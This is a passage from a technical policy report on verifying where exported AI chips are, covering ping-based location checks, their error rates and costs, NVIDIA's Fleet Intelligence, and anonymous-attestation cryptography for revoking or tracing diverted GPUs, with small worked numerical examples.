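### Forbidden, unproven or silent

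"Failing" a location check can mean three different things. The table shows them for a GPU that is supposed to be in Singapore.

| Finding | Example | What it could justify |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of a forbidden place | A landmark in Wuhan gets a signed reply in 3 ms, so the GPU is within 450 km of Wuhan, an area entirely in mainland China | Revocation, once somebody has confirmed the measurement |
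| Failure to prove a permitted place | The Singapore landmark gets a signed reply in 40 ms, so the GPU could be up to 6,000 km away | Another test, then questions to the owner |
| No reply | The Singapore landmark hears nothing | Questions to the owner |

Only proof of a forbidden place counts directly against the chip, and it will be rare. It usually requires landmarks in or very near China, where, as Brass and Aarne point out, the authorities could more easily take control of them. It also requires a holder who lets the chip answer such a landmark quickly. A regulator would mostly catch holders who were careless or did not know about the check. (Proof can also come from outside the timing system, for example if an inspector reads the GPU's serial number in a Shenzhen data centre.)

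A chip can fail to prove that it is in a permitted place for too many innocent reasons for the failure to justify revocation. The owner's traffic may take a roundabout route, or the nearest landmark may be down for repairs. If NVIDIA revoked chips for failing a test that used the speed-of-light limit, it might revoke more than half of the chips that were never diverted in some places. A fairer response is to repeat the test from a closer landmark.

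A missing reply is even weaker evidence. Avellar and Grunewald note that delay-based checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, because a GPU in a crate can't respond. The GPU may also be broken, or its owner may keep it off outside networks. If a chip hasn't replied for a long time, that is a good reason to ask where it is, and a notice to BIS under the Chip Security Act would only start that inquiry.

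### What the tests show

The method works on chips that companies already own. According to Transformer, developers have demonstrated it on NVIDIA's H100, a GPU from the generation before Blackwell, using servers rented from Google Cloud Run as landmarks, so a regulator might not need to build its own network. The demonstration does not show how often the method would catch an owner who was trying to hide a chip.

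Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, give more detailed measurements from five rented GPUs. They tested whether a customer could check a GPU's identity, model and rough location without any key from the manufacturer. Their first location test, which measured round-trip times between a machine in Sofia and 30 reference points, was coarse, and the tightest distance limit it gave was 3,168 km. The timings ruled out nine of the eleven false locations they tested, including Sydney and New York, but did not rule out Reykjavik.

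A denser network did much better. Alpay and Alpay used RIPE Atlas, a public system of measurement probes around the world, to time a machine containing a Blackwell B200. The nearest probe got an answer in 0.79 ms, which puts the machine within 79 km if the signal travelled at fibre speed, or about 118 km if it travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. Together, the probes placed the machine within 44 km of the data centre the provider had named and excluded all eleven decoys. For an older V100 GPU, whose nearest landmark was farther away, the error was 270 km, which is small enough to distinguish Sofia from Sydney but too large for Hanoi.

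One of the 169 probes in the B200 test reported a response in less than a millisecond, which was physically impossible from its registered location. Alpay and Alpay attributed this to an error in that location and discarded the result. In an enforcement system, the same kind of error could falsely "prove" that a legitimate chip was in China, because the proof relies on the probe's registered location as well as the speed of light.

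The B200 test was also easier than a regulator's task would be. The probes timed a network port on the host computer, not a signature from the GPU, and the provider was not trying to deceive anyone. Alpay and Alpay connect the location to a particular GPU through a hardware fingerprint, a pattern of tiny differences in how long each part of the chip takes to reach memory. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes using fingerprints instead of stored keys, because somebody with physical access might extract a key. Its method recognised GPUs again with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. A fingerprint adds little for a diverted chip whose key is still secret, and it would defeat the purpose of anonymous attestation by giving each chip a permanent identifier.

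### CSET's assessment

The broadest comparison of methods comes from Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who published *Tracking AI Chips* in 2026. As Feldgoise told Tavenner, they required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and applied these four criteria to five kinds of method:

- physical inspections;
- mail-in inspections, in which the owner sends chips back for checking;
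- video inspections;
- inventory management tools;
- geolocation, which includes satellite positioning, inference from network connections, and ping-based verification.

Only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four criteria. The other methods all failed on security, and some also failed on verifiability or accuracy. Avellar and Grunewald rate mail-in inspections more favorably, describing random requests to return a chip as highly effective. They agree with the positive assessment of ping-based verification, which they rate as highly effective and not invasive.

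CSET then compared the two methods that passed by simulating more than 10 million scenarios and calculating each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it could be expected to detect. Physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings. This strongly supports using pings as the routine check, though a simulation cannot show how real smugglers would respond, and Feldgoise says that the amount of smuggling the method would deter is "unknowable". Detections per dollar also leave out the quality of the evidence. An inspector who finds a GPU in Shenzhen has confirmed where it is, while a ping usually produces a lead that someone must follow up. CSET recommends physical inspections as a supplement for this reason.

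CSET puts the best accuracy of ping-based verification at about 20 miles (32 km), according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). At fibre speed, a third of a millisecond of unexplained delay in a ping is enough to cause an error that large. This accuracy is usually sufficient to tell which country a chip is in, but not to distinguish neighbouring data centres. No location check can show who is using the chip, since a Chinese company can rent a GPU in Johor over the internet without moving it.

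#### The cost of the landmarks

Brass and Aarne thought that at most several dozen landmark servers would cover the world. They estimated, very tentatively, that each would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. At those prices, forty servers would cost between $300,000 and $900,000 over three years, which fits their estimate of less than $1 million in total for several years.

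Later estimates are higher. Transformer reports an IAPS figure of 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (R Street Institute, 2026) gives CSET's range as 39 to 500 servers. Even $12.5 million, spread over only 100,000 chips, comes to $125 a year for a chip that may have cost about $30,000, so the cost of the landmarks should not decide whether to use them. Paying people to investigate the results would probably cost more.

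### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

Fleet Intelligence, the software that NVIDIA is imposing on foreign neoclouds, already combines location with attestation. The company introduced it in 2025 as a free service for monitoring large numbers of GPUs. The owner installs a small program on each server. NVIDIA says the program is open source, cannot change the server's configuration, and collects data on power use, temperature, performance, hardware faults and software versions. Most customers presumably want it for this monitoring, since an overheating GPU costs them money.

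Fleet Intelligence also runs NVIDIA's attestation procedure on each GPU, every day or on demand. Each GPU signs with its own certificate, so NVIDIA can identify every chip that attests. The software estimates location from the delay in communicating with NVIDIA's servers, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, which relays a Reuters report. NVIDIA's technical introduction gives no margin of error for location.

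The requirement NVIDIA announced for foreign neoclouds on 30 November 2026 is meant to give them evidence to show in BIS audits. The company also said it would keep checking shipments at customers' sites. Voltgrid News points out that NVIDIA has not said what will happen to operators that refuse, or whether BIS will get the data outside audits.

The service covers about 100,000 GPUs, less than a quarter of the number that smugglers may have moved into China in two years. The two groups probably overlap very little, because a laboratory with smuggled GPUs has no reason to install the program. The requirement should work better against a neocloud that diverts part of a legitimate order. If the neocloud bought 5,000 GPUs and only 4,000 ever report, NVIDIA can ask it about the other 1,000.

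Fleet Intelligence monitors older Hopper GPUs, including the H100, but supports attestation only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin. For an H100, the service therefore lacks the signed proof that would tie a location to a particular chip. The H100 demonstration suggests that NVIDIA could provide this proof.

Lawful customers may accept the requirement if it makes buying easier. In November BIS began requiring licences to export advanced chips to Malaysia and four other countries it considers at high risk of diversion. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, a server supplier with a regional hub in Malaysia, worries about "vilifying an entire region", but he told Martin that his company would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approved for GPUs. Customers who have to prove good faith anyway may prefer running a program on their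 servers to having an inspector visit.

### The security objection

Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a think tank, argues that a worldwide system of location checks would create two new targets for hackers. One is the trusted execution environment, the protected part of the chip that holds its attestation keys and shields customers' data from the host computer. Dalton fears that adding a communication pathway to this environment would create a vulnerability in every covered chip and defeat the environment's purpose. The other is the network of landmark servers, which would connect to every chip it tracks and which attackers could flood with traffic until it stopped working.

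Supporters reply that the check needs very little from the chip. Transformer notes that the check neither reveals a chip's exact location nor exposes the data the chip is processing. The Decoder, citing Reuters, reports that software experts think location verification is possible without compromising a chip's security.

The supporters are mostly right about the chip itself. NVIDIA's GPUs already sign random numbers that remote verifiers send through the host computer, so a landmark could use the same route without giving the protected environment its own network connection. But a landmark near a border needs a very fast answer, and NVIDIA might have to write new firmware to provide one. CSET considered doing the signing in software, firmware or hardware. Software is the cheapest option but the least secure. New hardware is the most secure but can't help with chips already in use, so CSET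 recommended firmware. Dalton considers this only the least bad choice. Any new code that handles outside messages can contain mistakes, and a mistake here would affect hospitals and banks as well as smugglers. That risk is a good reason for NVIDIA to keep the code small and let outsiders examine it, but hardly a reason to abandon the idea.

Dalton's concern about the landmarks is harder to dismiss. Brass and Aarne also worry about attackers taking over landmarks, and suggest locked racks and servers that can run only the necessary programs. Those precautions would not stop somebody from flooding a landmark with traffic. If the Singapore landmark went down for a day, every honest GPU that depended on it would fail to prove it was in a permitted place. If verifiers automatically rejected those chips, an attacker could shut down a whole region's confidential-computing business without touching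 a GPU. Verifiers could largely avoid this danger by responding to an inconclusive result only with another test.

### How far to trust a flag

Suppose a regulator monitors 100,000 chips, of which 200 are diverted. In one round of checks, the system flags 10% of the diverted chips as being in a forbidden place, and wrongly flags 0.1% of the honest ones. (The numbers are illustrative.) It then produces

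$$200 \times 0.10 = 20 \text{ correct flags} \quad\text{and}\quad 99{,}800 \times 0.001 \approx 100 \text{ false ones}.$$

Only 20 of the 120 flags, or one in six, are correct. An error rate of one in a thousand produces this many false flags because there are 499 legitimate chips for every diverted one. If NVIDIA revoked every flagged chip, it would revoke five legitimate chips for each diverted one, and 180 diverted chips would remain in use.

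Frequent checks make this worse. If each honest chip had an independent 0.1% chance of being falsely flagged every day, about 30% of them would be flagged at least once within a year. Real errors would probably cluster in a few badly connected data centres instead, which would make them easier to diagnose but leave those data centres with most of the false flags. Either way, an error rate is hard to interpret without the period it covers.

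Before the check, the odds that a given chip is diverted are 1 to 499. A flag is 100 times as likely for a diverted chip as for an honest one, so it raises the odds to about 1 to 5. To be 95% sure that the chip is diverted, a regulator needs odds of 19 to 1, which requires further evidence that is about 95 times as likely if the chip is diverted as if it is not.

A second flag with the same error rates would be enough, but only if the two flags could not both be wrong for the same reason. Repeating the test from the same landmark would not be enough, because an error in that landmark's recorded position would spoil both measurements. Testing from a landmark that has a different operator and a verified position would be much better. Evidence about the sale also helps. If 10% of the chips in a batch of 100,000 had been diverted, the test would produce 1,000 correct flags and 90 false ones,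 so 92% of the flags would be correct. A flag on a chip from a reseller that has since vanished therefore deserves more trust than the same flag on a chip from a well-known cloud company.

Avellar and Grunewald recommend investigating suspected violations and taking enforcement action only if the investigation confirms them. For revocation, that would mean at least taking a confirming measurement from an independent landmark, checking that no licence allows the chip to be where it seems to be, and giving the recorded owner a chance to produce the chip. The flag was wrong if the owner can show the chip to an inspector in Singapore; otherwise, NVIDIA has a much better reason to revoke the certificate than a timing measurement alone.

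An investigator can do all of this with today's certificates. But after an anonymous report, the investigator would have no owner to question and no serial number to look for. The landmarks would therefore have to collect all the corroborating measurements while the chip was still connected, and the decision to revoke would depend on those measurements alone.

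## Blocking the chip that sent an incriminating report

Suppose a landmark server in Wuhan gets an anonymous reply in 3 ms, fast enough to prove that the GPU that sent it is in mainland China. The signature shows only that the sender is one of perhaps a million GPUs of the same model. Verifiers can still reject all later attestations from this GPU, because the report it sent contains enough information to recognise its key without knowing what the key is.

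### Tying the measurement to the report

The chip signs a reply, and the landmark measures how long the reply took. Anyone who could attach the 3 ms measurement to another chip's signature could make verifiers block the wrong chip.

In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), the server checks the chip's signature on the same reply that it times, but that signature comes from a key unique to the chip. An anonymous chip can do much the same with a group signature. The landmark sends a fresh random number $n$, and the chip signs the message

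$$m = (\text{purpose}, \text{landmark}, n).$$

The purpose marks the message as a location report, so nobody can pass off a signature the chip once gave to a bank as a signed location report. The chip then computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of $m$, its pair $(B, K)$ and the rest of its proof. The signature depends on that hash, so changing $n$ or swapping the pair invalidates the signature.

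The landmark signs a record of its own,

$$E = \text{Sign}_{\text{landmark}}\big(n,\ T,\ t,\ H(\sigma)\big),$$

where $T$ is the date and time, $t$ is the reply time and $H(\sigma)$ is the hash of the chip's signature $\sigma$. The record fits only that signature, and the signature fits only that $n$. Because the landmark never uses $n$ again, neither half of the evidence is any use in another case.

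An outsider can't frame a GPU in Singapore by forwarding the Wuhan landmark's number to it, because Singapore is more than 3,000 km from Wuhan, so the answer would take at least 20 ms. The landmark's operator could frame the GPU by recording a false time, and an honest operator could be wrong about the landmark's position. A second, independent landmark protects against both. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), a protocol for proving the location of internet addresses, adds signatures and hashes to ordinary pings and combines the results in a way that tolerates a large share of dishonest participants.

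Anonymity makes a second measurement harder to use, because if the chip picked a new random base $B$ for every reply, nobody could show that two landmarks had timed the same chip. The chip could instead use one pair $(B, K)$ for all its replies in a session. Only one key turns $B$ into $K$, so matching pairs must come from the same chip. The next session would use a new pair with no visible connection to the old one.

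Anonymous signatures also take more computation than ordinary ones, and the extra delay weakens the distance limit. The slow steps in Brickell and Li's 2010 scheme do not depend on the message, so the chip could choose $B$, compute $K$ and prepare most of the proof before the landmark starts its clock. Only one hash and a few multiplications would remain. The chip must never use the same preparation twice, because two signatures made from the same random numbers would reveal the key.

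### Proving that a key is not on the list

Signature-based revocation, which Brickell and Li introduced in *Enhanced Privacy ID* (2007), starts when a verifier sends a suspect signature to a *revocation manager*, possibly the issuer itself. The manager takes the pair out of the signature and publishes it. Call this pair $(B', K')$, where

$$K' = (B')^{f'}$$

and $f'$ is the diverted chip's secret key. From then on, every chip that signs anything must prove that its own key $f$ does not turn $B'$ into $K'$.

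If the proof consisted of sending $(B')^f$ for the verifier to compare with $K'$, blocking one smuggled GPU would take away every honest GPU's anonymity. *Lattice EPID with Efficient Revocation* (Jeudy and Sanders, 2026) explains that a chip would send the same value every time it signed against that entry, so verifiers could use the value to trace it.

The 2007 scheme disguises the comparison with a random exponent $x$, which the chip chooses afresh each time. The chip sends

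$$U = (B')^x, \qquad V = (K')^x, \qquad W = U^f.$$

It also proves in zero knowledge that it computed all three correctly, and that the $f$ in $W$ is the key behind its current pair $(B, K)$. The verifier rejects the signature if $V = W$. Since

$$V = (B')^{x f'} \quad\text{and}\quad W = (B')^{x f},$$

the two are equal exactly when $f = f'$. A new $x$ gives three new numbers, so the proofs don't link one report to the next.

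As an example with small numbers, suppose all arithmetic is modulo 23, keeping only the remainder after division by 23, and every base is a power of 2. The diverted GPU has the key 7. It chose the base 4 for its incriminating report, and $4^7 = 16{,}384$ leaves a remainder of 8, so the manager lists the pair $(4, 8)$. The diverted GPU and an honest GPU with the key 3 then each try to send another report.

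| | Honest GPU, $f = 3$ | Diverted GPU, $f = 7$ |
|---|---|---|
| New pair $(B, K)$ | $(13, 12)$ | $(3, 2)$ |
| Random $x$ | 2 | 5 |
| $U = 4^x$ | 16 | 12 |
| $V = 8^x$ | 18 | 16 |
| $W = U^f$ | 2 | 16 |
| Result | $V \ne W$, accepted | $V = W$, rejected |

The diverted GPU's new pair, $(3, 2)$, differs from the listed one, but $V$ and $W$ are equal for any $x$ it picks. With numbers this small, anyone could find the key by trying every possibility. The 2010 scheme uses 256-bit keys at its higher security level, which makes that search infeasible.

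In the 2010 scheme, the chip must compute at least two more exponentiations for each entry on the revocation list. In Jeudy and Sanders' version, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, signatures grow from about 170 KB with ten entries to 5.3 MB with a thousand.

A listing affects only future signatures and, unlike the listing of a leaked key, does not reveal which earlier signatures the chip made. Brickell and Li note that a verifier can't check an old signature against a newer list. A cloud marketplace that accepted the diverted GPU last week would have to request a new report from it to find out that the chip had been listed.

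The manager also cannot tell how many chips are on the list. If the GPU sent five incriminating reports with different bases before the first listing took effect, the five entries could come from one chip or five. In a hall with 1,000 smuggled GPUs, one report blocks only the GPU that sent it, and the other 999 can go on attesting until each sends an incriminating report of its own.

### Pseudonyms that last for one period

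A landmark can use *epoch pseudonyms* to block the chip quickly, before anyone has reviewed the evidence. Lueks, Alpár and colleagues designed them in *Fast Revocation of Attribute-Based Credentials for Both Users and Verifiers* for electronic identity cards, which have little computing power. Their cards use a separate secret number for revocation, but the chip can use its key $f$ instead.

Time is divided into periods, such as months. Instead of choosing a random base, the chip calculates one from the period $e$ and the verifier's name $s$:

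$$B_{e,s} = H(e \,\|\, s), \qquad P_{e,s} = (B_{e,s})^f.$$

The symbol $\|$ joins the two pieces of text, and $H$ here is a hash function that outputs an element of the mathematical group. The value $P_{e,s}$ is the chip's pseudonym for that verifier in that period.

The diverted GPU in the earlier example has the key 7. If the base for the Wuhan landmark in November is 6, the GPU's pseudonym is $6^7$, which is 3 modulo 23, and the GPU includes this pseudonym in every November report to that landmark. In December the base changes to 16 and the pseudonym becomes 18. With numbers of realistic size, nobody who lacks the key can tell that the two pseudonyms belong to one chip. The landmark can therefore link a chip's November reports to each other, but not to its December reports or its reports to other verifiers.

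If the incriminating report arrives on 10 November, the landmark can refuse pseudonym 3 for the rest of the month. It only has to look the number up in a table, and the chip doesn't need to prove anything extra. The block stops working on 1 December, when the chip's pseudonym changes to 18. To renew the block, the landmark would have to calculate the new pseudonym, which requires the key.

Lueks and colleagues get around this by giving a revocation authority the secret number of every revoked card, from which it computes a fresh blocklist for each period and verifier. Such a system could handle enough revocations for smuggled chips. They cite a Belgian identity-card revocation list with more than 375,000 entries, not far below the estimate of 450,000 smuggled chips. But the authority needs each chip's secret, and the holder of a diverted GPU, unlike the owner of a lost identity card, will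 not hand it over. The other source they consider is an agent that stores everyone's secrets, but that agent could also link any honest chip's reports.

The manager can make the block permanent more simply by combining the two methods. The November pseudonym, $3$, is the base, $6$, raised to the chip's key, so the manager can add the pair $(6, 3)$ to the signature-based list. The landmark would block the pseudonym at once, and the listing would take over after review. The listing also extends the block to other verifiers. A cloud marketplace can't use the landmark's table because it sees different pseudonyms, but it can make every chip prove that its key did not produce $(6, 3)$.

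Lawful owners lose some privacy with pseudonyms, because a landmark can link each chip's reports for a limited period and count the chips that report. A shorter period reduces this loss but shortens the block. A period that never ended would make the pseudonym permanent, as a fixed verifier-specific base does in Direct Anonymous Attestation. Brickell and Li say privacy advocates disliked that fixed base. The chip should also calculate the base itself because, as Lueks and colleagues point out, a verifier that supplied the base could disguise an old one and link reports that should be separate. The chip therefore needs a reasonably trustworthy source for the date, which the timing check alone did not require.

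### From the report to a listing

No regulator has yet adopted a procedure for this. One that fits the cryptography would have six steps.

1. The landmark submits the chip's report, its own signed record, and a confirming record from an independent landmark.
2. The revocation manager checks the signatures, the reply times and the landmarks' recorded positions.
3. The manager puts the pair from the report on a provisional list, and moves it to the main list if nobody successfully objects within, say, 14 days.
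4. Verifiers download the new list and send it to each chip that wants to attest.
5. An owner who thinks the listing is a mistake can appeal, before or after it takes effect.
6. If the appeal succeeds, the manager deletes the pair and publishes a new version of the list.

In the review, the manager must first check that a genuine chip made the signature. Brickell and Li require this because a malicious verifier could otherwise add invented pairs to the revocation list. Their 2007 scheme also has the manager examine "physical evidences", which it does not specify. Their security proof omits this examination and allows anyone to revoke an honest chip using one of its signatures. The mathematics guarantees that the listed chip made the report, but only the reviewers can judge whether it should be blocked.

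The reviewers also have to consider lawful chips in China, whose export licences they can't look up from an anonymous report. A manufacturer could put chips licensed for China in a separate group with its own public key, so their signatures would show that they were licensed. Brickell and Li propose something similar for driving licences, which would reveal only the group they belong to. But a licensed chip would then be anonymous among far fewer chips.

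The provisional list exists because the manager has no address to send a warning to. A chip can check whether it is on the list by raising each listed base to its own key and comparing the result with the value paired with that base. Jeudy and Sanders include such a check in their formal definition of EPID. The GPU could then alert its owner without telling anybody else. The holder of a diverted GPU would get the same warning, and could perhaps keep attesting for two more weeks unless landmarks and marketplaces refused GPUs on the provisional list.

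Distributing the list is not trivial, because a verifier with an old copy may accept a blocked chip. Intel instructs EPID verifiers to download the lists periodically and check the version number. Intel also used EPID to attest its Software Guard Extensions, a protected mode of its processors. Intel's *What Is the Purpose of Retrieving the Signature Revocation List* (2022) says that the attestation service for this mode returned the list unsigned, so somebody could have modified it in transit. According to another Intel support page (2022), an empty response meant that no list existed for the group.

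For diverted chips, the manager should sign and number every list, even an empty one, so that nobody can mistake a missing list for an empty one. Chips should refuse lists without the manager's signature, as the 2007 scheme already provides. Refusing unsigned lists would also protect honest chips from malformed entries, which Jeudy and Sanders warn can cause security problems in schemes that assume an honest list.

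### When a lawful owner is on the list

Suppose a database error places two Singapore landmarks in Wuhan, and the reviewers miss it. A lawful GPU in Singapore answers both within a millisecond, so the manager lists its pair. The next time a customer asks for an attestation, the GPU does not sign.

A secure scheme has *non-frameability*, which means that nobody can get an honest chip revoked with a signature it did not make. The listed report therefore came from this GPU, so an owner contesting the revocation has to dispute where the GPU was when it signed.

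To appeal without a name on record, the owner must first show that the entry concerns its GPU. The manager sends a fresh random number, and the GPU signs it using the listed base $B'$ instead of a random one. The new signature contains $(B')^f$ and a proof that a genuine GPU computed it. If $(B')^f$ equals $K'$, the GPU must be the one on the list. For the entry $(4, 8)$, only a GPU with the key 7 can produce 8 from 4. The manager learns neither the key nor a serial number.

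Ordinary EPID software would refuse to make this signature because the key is on the list, so NVIDIA would have to build a separate appeal function. Only the owner should be able to start it, because anyone else who could start it could test whether a particular GPU had made a report they had kept.

The owner also has to show that the GPU was not in China. Its present location isn't enough, since a smuggler could send a GPU back to Singapore for the appeal. A report from shortly before the disputed one would be much better evidence. If the owner has kept one that a correctly registered Singapore landmark timed an hour earlier, the GPU can claim it in the same way, by signing again with its base. Nobody could have moved the GPU more than 3,000 km and reinstalled it within that hour. This is a reason for owners to keep their reports and the landmarks' signed records.

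Many owners will not have such an alibi, particularly if their chips report once a month. They could show the manager installation records or let an inspector see the GPU. Either would reveal their identity to the manager but not to customers or marketplaces. The manager should also survey the landmarks again. If their positions are wrong, it should remove every entry that depended on them without waiting for other owners to appeal.

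A different owner might buy a GPU in Singapore without knowing that it had spent a year in Wuhan. Blocking the GPU was correct, and the owner can prove only that it is in a permitted place now. The manager would need a policy for such cases. Reinstating the GPU seems reasonable if the owner can show that they bought it honestly, because blocking it no longer keeps any computing power out of China.

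Reinstating the GPU is technically easy. Its key never left the silicon, so it doesn't need a new credential. Once the manager deletes the pair, the GPU can sign against the new list. The GPU must check for further entries, since it may have sent several reports with different bases. According to Intel's glossary of EPID terms, each verifier can keep its own blacklist, so verifiers may also need to remove the GPU from theirs.

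### What an informed holder loses

Signature-based revocation requires an incriminating report from the chip, which a holder who understands the system can avoid sending. Under Avellar and Grunewald's proposal, BIS would periodically ask exporters or users to start a ping to the nearest landmark. The holder in China can ignore the request or let the chip answer slowly. If one in a hundred of the estimated 450,000 smuggled chips still sent an incriminating report, the manager could add those 4,500 to the revocation list, but the other 445,500 would keep valid credentials.

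Even for the 4,500, the block matters only when they try to report again. In the reporting model, an unidentified holder loses nothing from a failed attempt to report, so the block leaves holders no worse off than if they had not reported.

Resale is a partial exception, because a GPU that sends no reports keeps an unrevoked credential, which a later buyer in a permitted country might want. This gives a cautious holder another small reason not to send reports.

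Listing the chip also removes a source of evidence. In the 2007 scheme, a chip that detects it is on the list stops before signing, and Brickell and Li point out that the verifier cannot tell whether the chip was revoked or was never a member of the group. The landmark in Wuhan would stop receiving responses from the GPU. The holder would learn that somebody had noticed the GPU and could keep the others in the building from answering landmarks.

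The remedy is still worth having if a regulator has already chosen anonymous attestation. It stops holders from selling confidential computing on diverted chips that landmarks have detected, without giving anyone the power to trace honest owners. But its designers wanted to protect an authentication scheme. Brickell and Li (2009), in *Enhanced Privacy ID*, concede that if an attacker extracts a key and never uses it, the issuer can probably never revoke it. They find this acceptable because an unused key does no damage to the scheme. The same is true of a diverted GPU that never signs anything, but that GPU can still be used every day to train models that the export controls were meant to prevent.

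## Identifying the chip behind a report

After a revocation manager blocks the GPU near Wuhan, investigators still don't know its serial number or who bought it. To find out, they need an *opener*, a party that can use a secret key to identify which chip made an anonymous signature. The chip maker has to plan for an opener from the start, because each chip must include its encrypted identity in everything it signs.

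### How opening works

*Foundations of Group Signatures* (Bellare, Micciancio and Warinschi, 2003) gives the formal definitions of group signatures and a construction that meets those definitions. Applied to GPUs, the construction has five steps.

1. The issuer gives GPU number $i$ its own signing key and a certificate that ties the key to that number.
2. To send a report, the GPU signs the message with this key, as in ordinary attestation.
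3. The GPU encrypts its number, public key, certificate and signature together under the opener's public key, and sends only the encrypted package.
4. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that the package contains a valid certificate and a valid signature on this message. The verifier checks the proof without seeing inside the package.
5. If an investigation calls for it, the opener decrypts the package and reads the number $i$.

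The proof prevents a holder from encrypting nonsense or another GPU's number. Bellare and colleagues require this protection to hold even if dishonest members pool their keys and steal the opener's key. Any valid signature they make must still open to one of them.

A dishonest opener could also lie about what it found. To prevent this, the opener can release the decrypted contents along with the random numbers that the GPU used to encrypt them. Anyone, including the distributor who supposedly sold GPU $i$, can then repeat the encryption and check that it produces the same package.

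That construction showed only that such a scheme was possible, but a practical one followed a year later. In *Short Group Signatures*, Boneh, Boyen and Shacham (2004) reduced the whole signature to 192 bytes, at a security level too low for a new chip today. They intended it for private attestation for computers and safety messages between cars.

In their scheme, each GPU has a value $A_i$ that serves as its name. The opener holds two secret numbers, $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$, and publishes three values chosen so that $u^{\xi_1} = v^{\xi_2} = h$. For each signature, the GPU picks fresh random numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and sends

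$$T_1 = u^{\alpha}, \qquad T_2 = v^{\beta}, \qquad T_3 = A_i\,h^{\alpha+\beta}.$$

The factor $h^{\alpha+\beta}$ masks the name. The opener can compute the mask, because $T_1^{\xi_1} = h^\alpha$ and $T_2^{\xi_2} = h^\beta$, and divides it out:

$$A_i = \frac{T_3}{T_1^{\xi_1}\,T_2^{\xi_2}}.$$

It then looks up $A_i$ in the issuer's table.

This example again uses small numbers, with all arithmetic modulo 23. Here $u = 2$, $v = 4$ and $h = 18$, the opener's secrets are 6 and 3, and the diverted GPU's name is 13. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 4$, the GPU's report from Wuhan contains $(4, 3, 12)$. The opener computes $4^6 \times 3^3$, which leaves a remainder of 8, and divides 12 by 8 to get 13, since $8 \times 13 = 104$ leaves a remainder of 12. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 3$, the GPU's next report contains $(2, 18, 6)$. It looks unrelated to the first report, but it also opens to 13.

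Direct Anonymous Attestation and EPID deliberately leave out the encrypted name to assure users that nobody is tracing them. An opener takes that assurance away from every lawful owner, because it can read the name on any chip's reports, whether or not the chip was diverted, including old reports that somebody has saved.

### Sharing the key and logging its use

One way to limit this power is to split the key. Suppose BIS holds the shares 2 and 1 of the secrets 6 and 3, and an independent auditor holds 4 and 2. For the report $(4, 3, 12)$, BIS computes $4^2 \times 3^1$, which is 2 modulo 23, and the auditor computes $4^4 \times 3^2$, which is 4. Multiplying the two results gives the mask, 8. Neither party can remove the mask alone, and neither has to show the other its share. Designers can also split the key among five parties so that any three can open a report, even if one share is lost.

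Splitting also makes logging more reliable. A single opener can decrypt a saved report on a laptop without telling anyone, so a duty to log each use would depend on the opener's honesty. If the auditor must take part in each decryption, it sees every request and can keep its own log. It can also demand the landmarks' evidence before it helps, and refuse requests beyond an agreed monthly limit.

The drawback is that every report requires a joint computation. Computers could finish the work quickly for a hall with 1,000 smuggled GPUs, but only if the auditor approved the requests in bulk, which would weaken the review the split was meant to provide.

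### Tying the power to the message

Libert and Joye call the opener's power "excessively strong" for some applications (*Group Signatures with Message-Dependent Opening in the Standard Model*). Yusuke Sakai and colleagues had proposed a remedy in 2012, and *Group Signatures with Message-Dependent Opening* (Emura, Hanaoka and colleagues, 2019) gives the full version. The remedy adds a second authority, the *admitter*, which decides which messages the opener may open and issues a token for each one. With a message's token, the opener can identify everyone who signed that message. Neither authority can identify a signer alone.

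The signer encrypts its identity using both the opener's public key and identity-based encryption, in which anyone can derive a public key from a piece of text, here the message. The admitter's master key can produce the matching secret key for any text, and the secret key for the message is the token.

Emura and colleagues give the example of a car park where each driver signs the date on entering. If someone commits a murder there, the admitter issues a single token for that day, which is all the help the opener needs to identify everyone who came in, however many cars there were. Drivers from every other day stay anonymous.

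For location reports, a great deal depends on what the GPU signs.

- If the message contains the landmark's fresh random number, every message is unique and each token opens a single report.
- If the message contains only "Wuhan landmark, 10 November", one token opens every reply from that day. A lawful GPU in Singapore that answered slowly would lose its anonymity too.
- If the landmark first times the GPU and then asks it to sign "proven to be in mainland China, November 2026", one token opens exactly the reports that matter.

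The last choice fits export control best, but it requires a second signature after the measurement. It also makes the admitter's decision hard to reverse, because a token keeps working even after the admitter erases its own key.

The more efficient version of the scheme has signatures of about 455 bytes, again at a dated security level, and allows any number of tokens. Its security proof assumes that somebody honestly generates all the keys at the start, including the members' signing keys. Foreign buyers would have to trust the chip maker, or whoever else generated the keys, not to keep copies.

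### Putting the condition inside the signature

A corrupt opener and a corrupt admitter could still open every signature together. *Bifurcated Signatures* (Libert, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) prevents this for signatures that do not meet a stated condition, because those signatures do not contain the signer's identity.

The signer evaluates a public rule $P$ on the message $M$, its identity $id$ and, if needed, some private information $w$. By convention, $P = 1$ means that the signer may stay anonymous and $P = 0$ means that it must be traceable. The signer then encrypts

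$$\big(1 - P(M, id, w)\big) \times id$$

under the opener's public key. If $P = 1$, the product is zero and the opener will find only a zero. If $P = 0$, the opener will find the identity. A zero-knowledge proof guarantees that the signer applied the rule correctly. Outsiders cannot tell from the signature which of the two it contains.

For export control, the rule would be that a GPU must be traceable if its measured location is in a forbidden region. The GPU cannot have access to the measurement while it is responding, so the check needs two stages.

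1. A landmark times the GPU's signed reply, and an independent landmark does the same in the same session.
2. Each landmark signs a record of its position and the reply time, and sends it to the GPU.
3. The GPU works out the area that both measurements allow. If that area lies entirely in forbidden territory, it encrypts its identity. Otherwise it encrypts zero.
4. The GPU signs the final report, and the verifier checks the proof.

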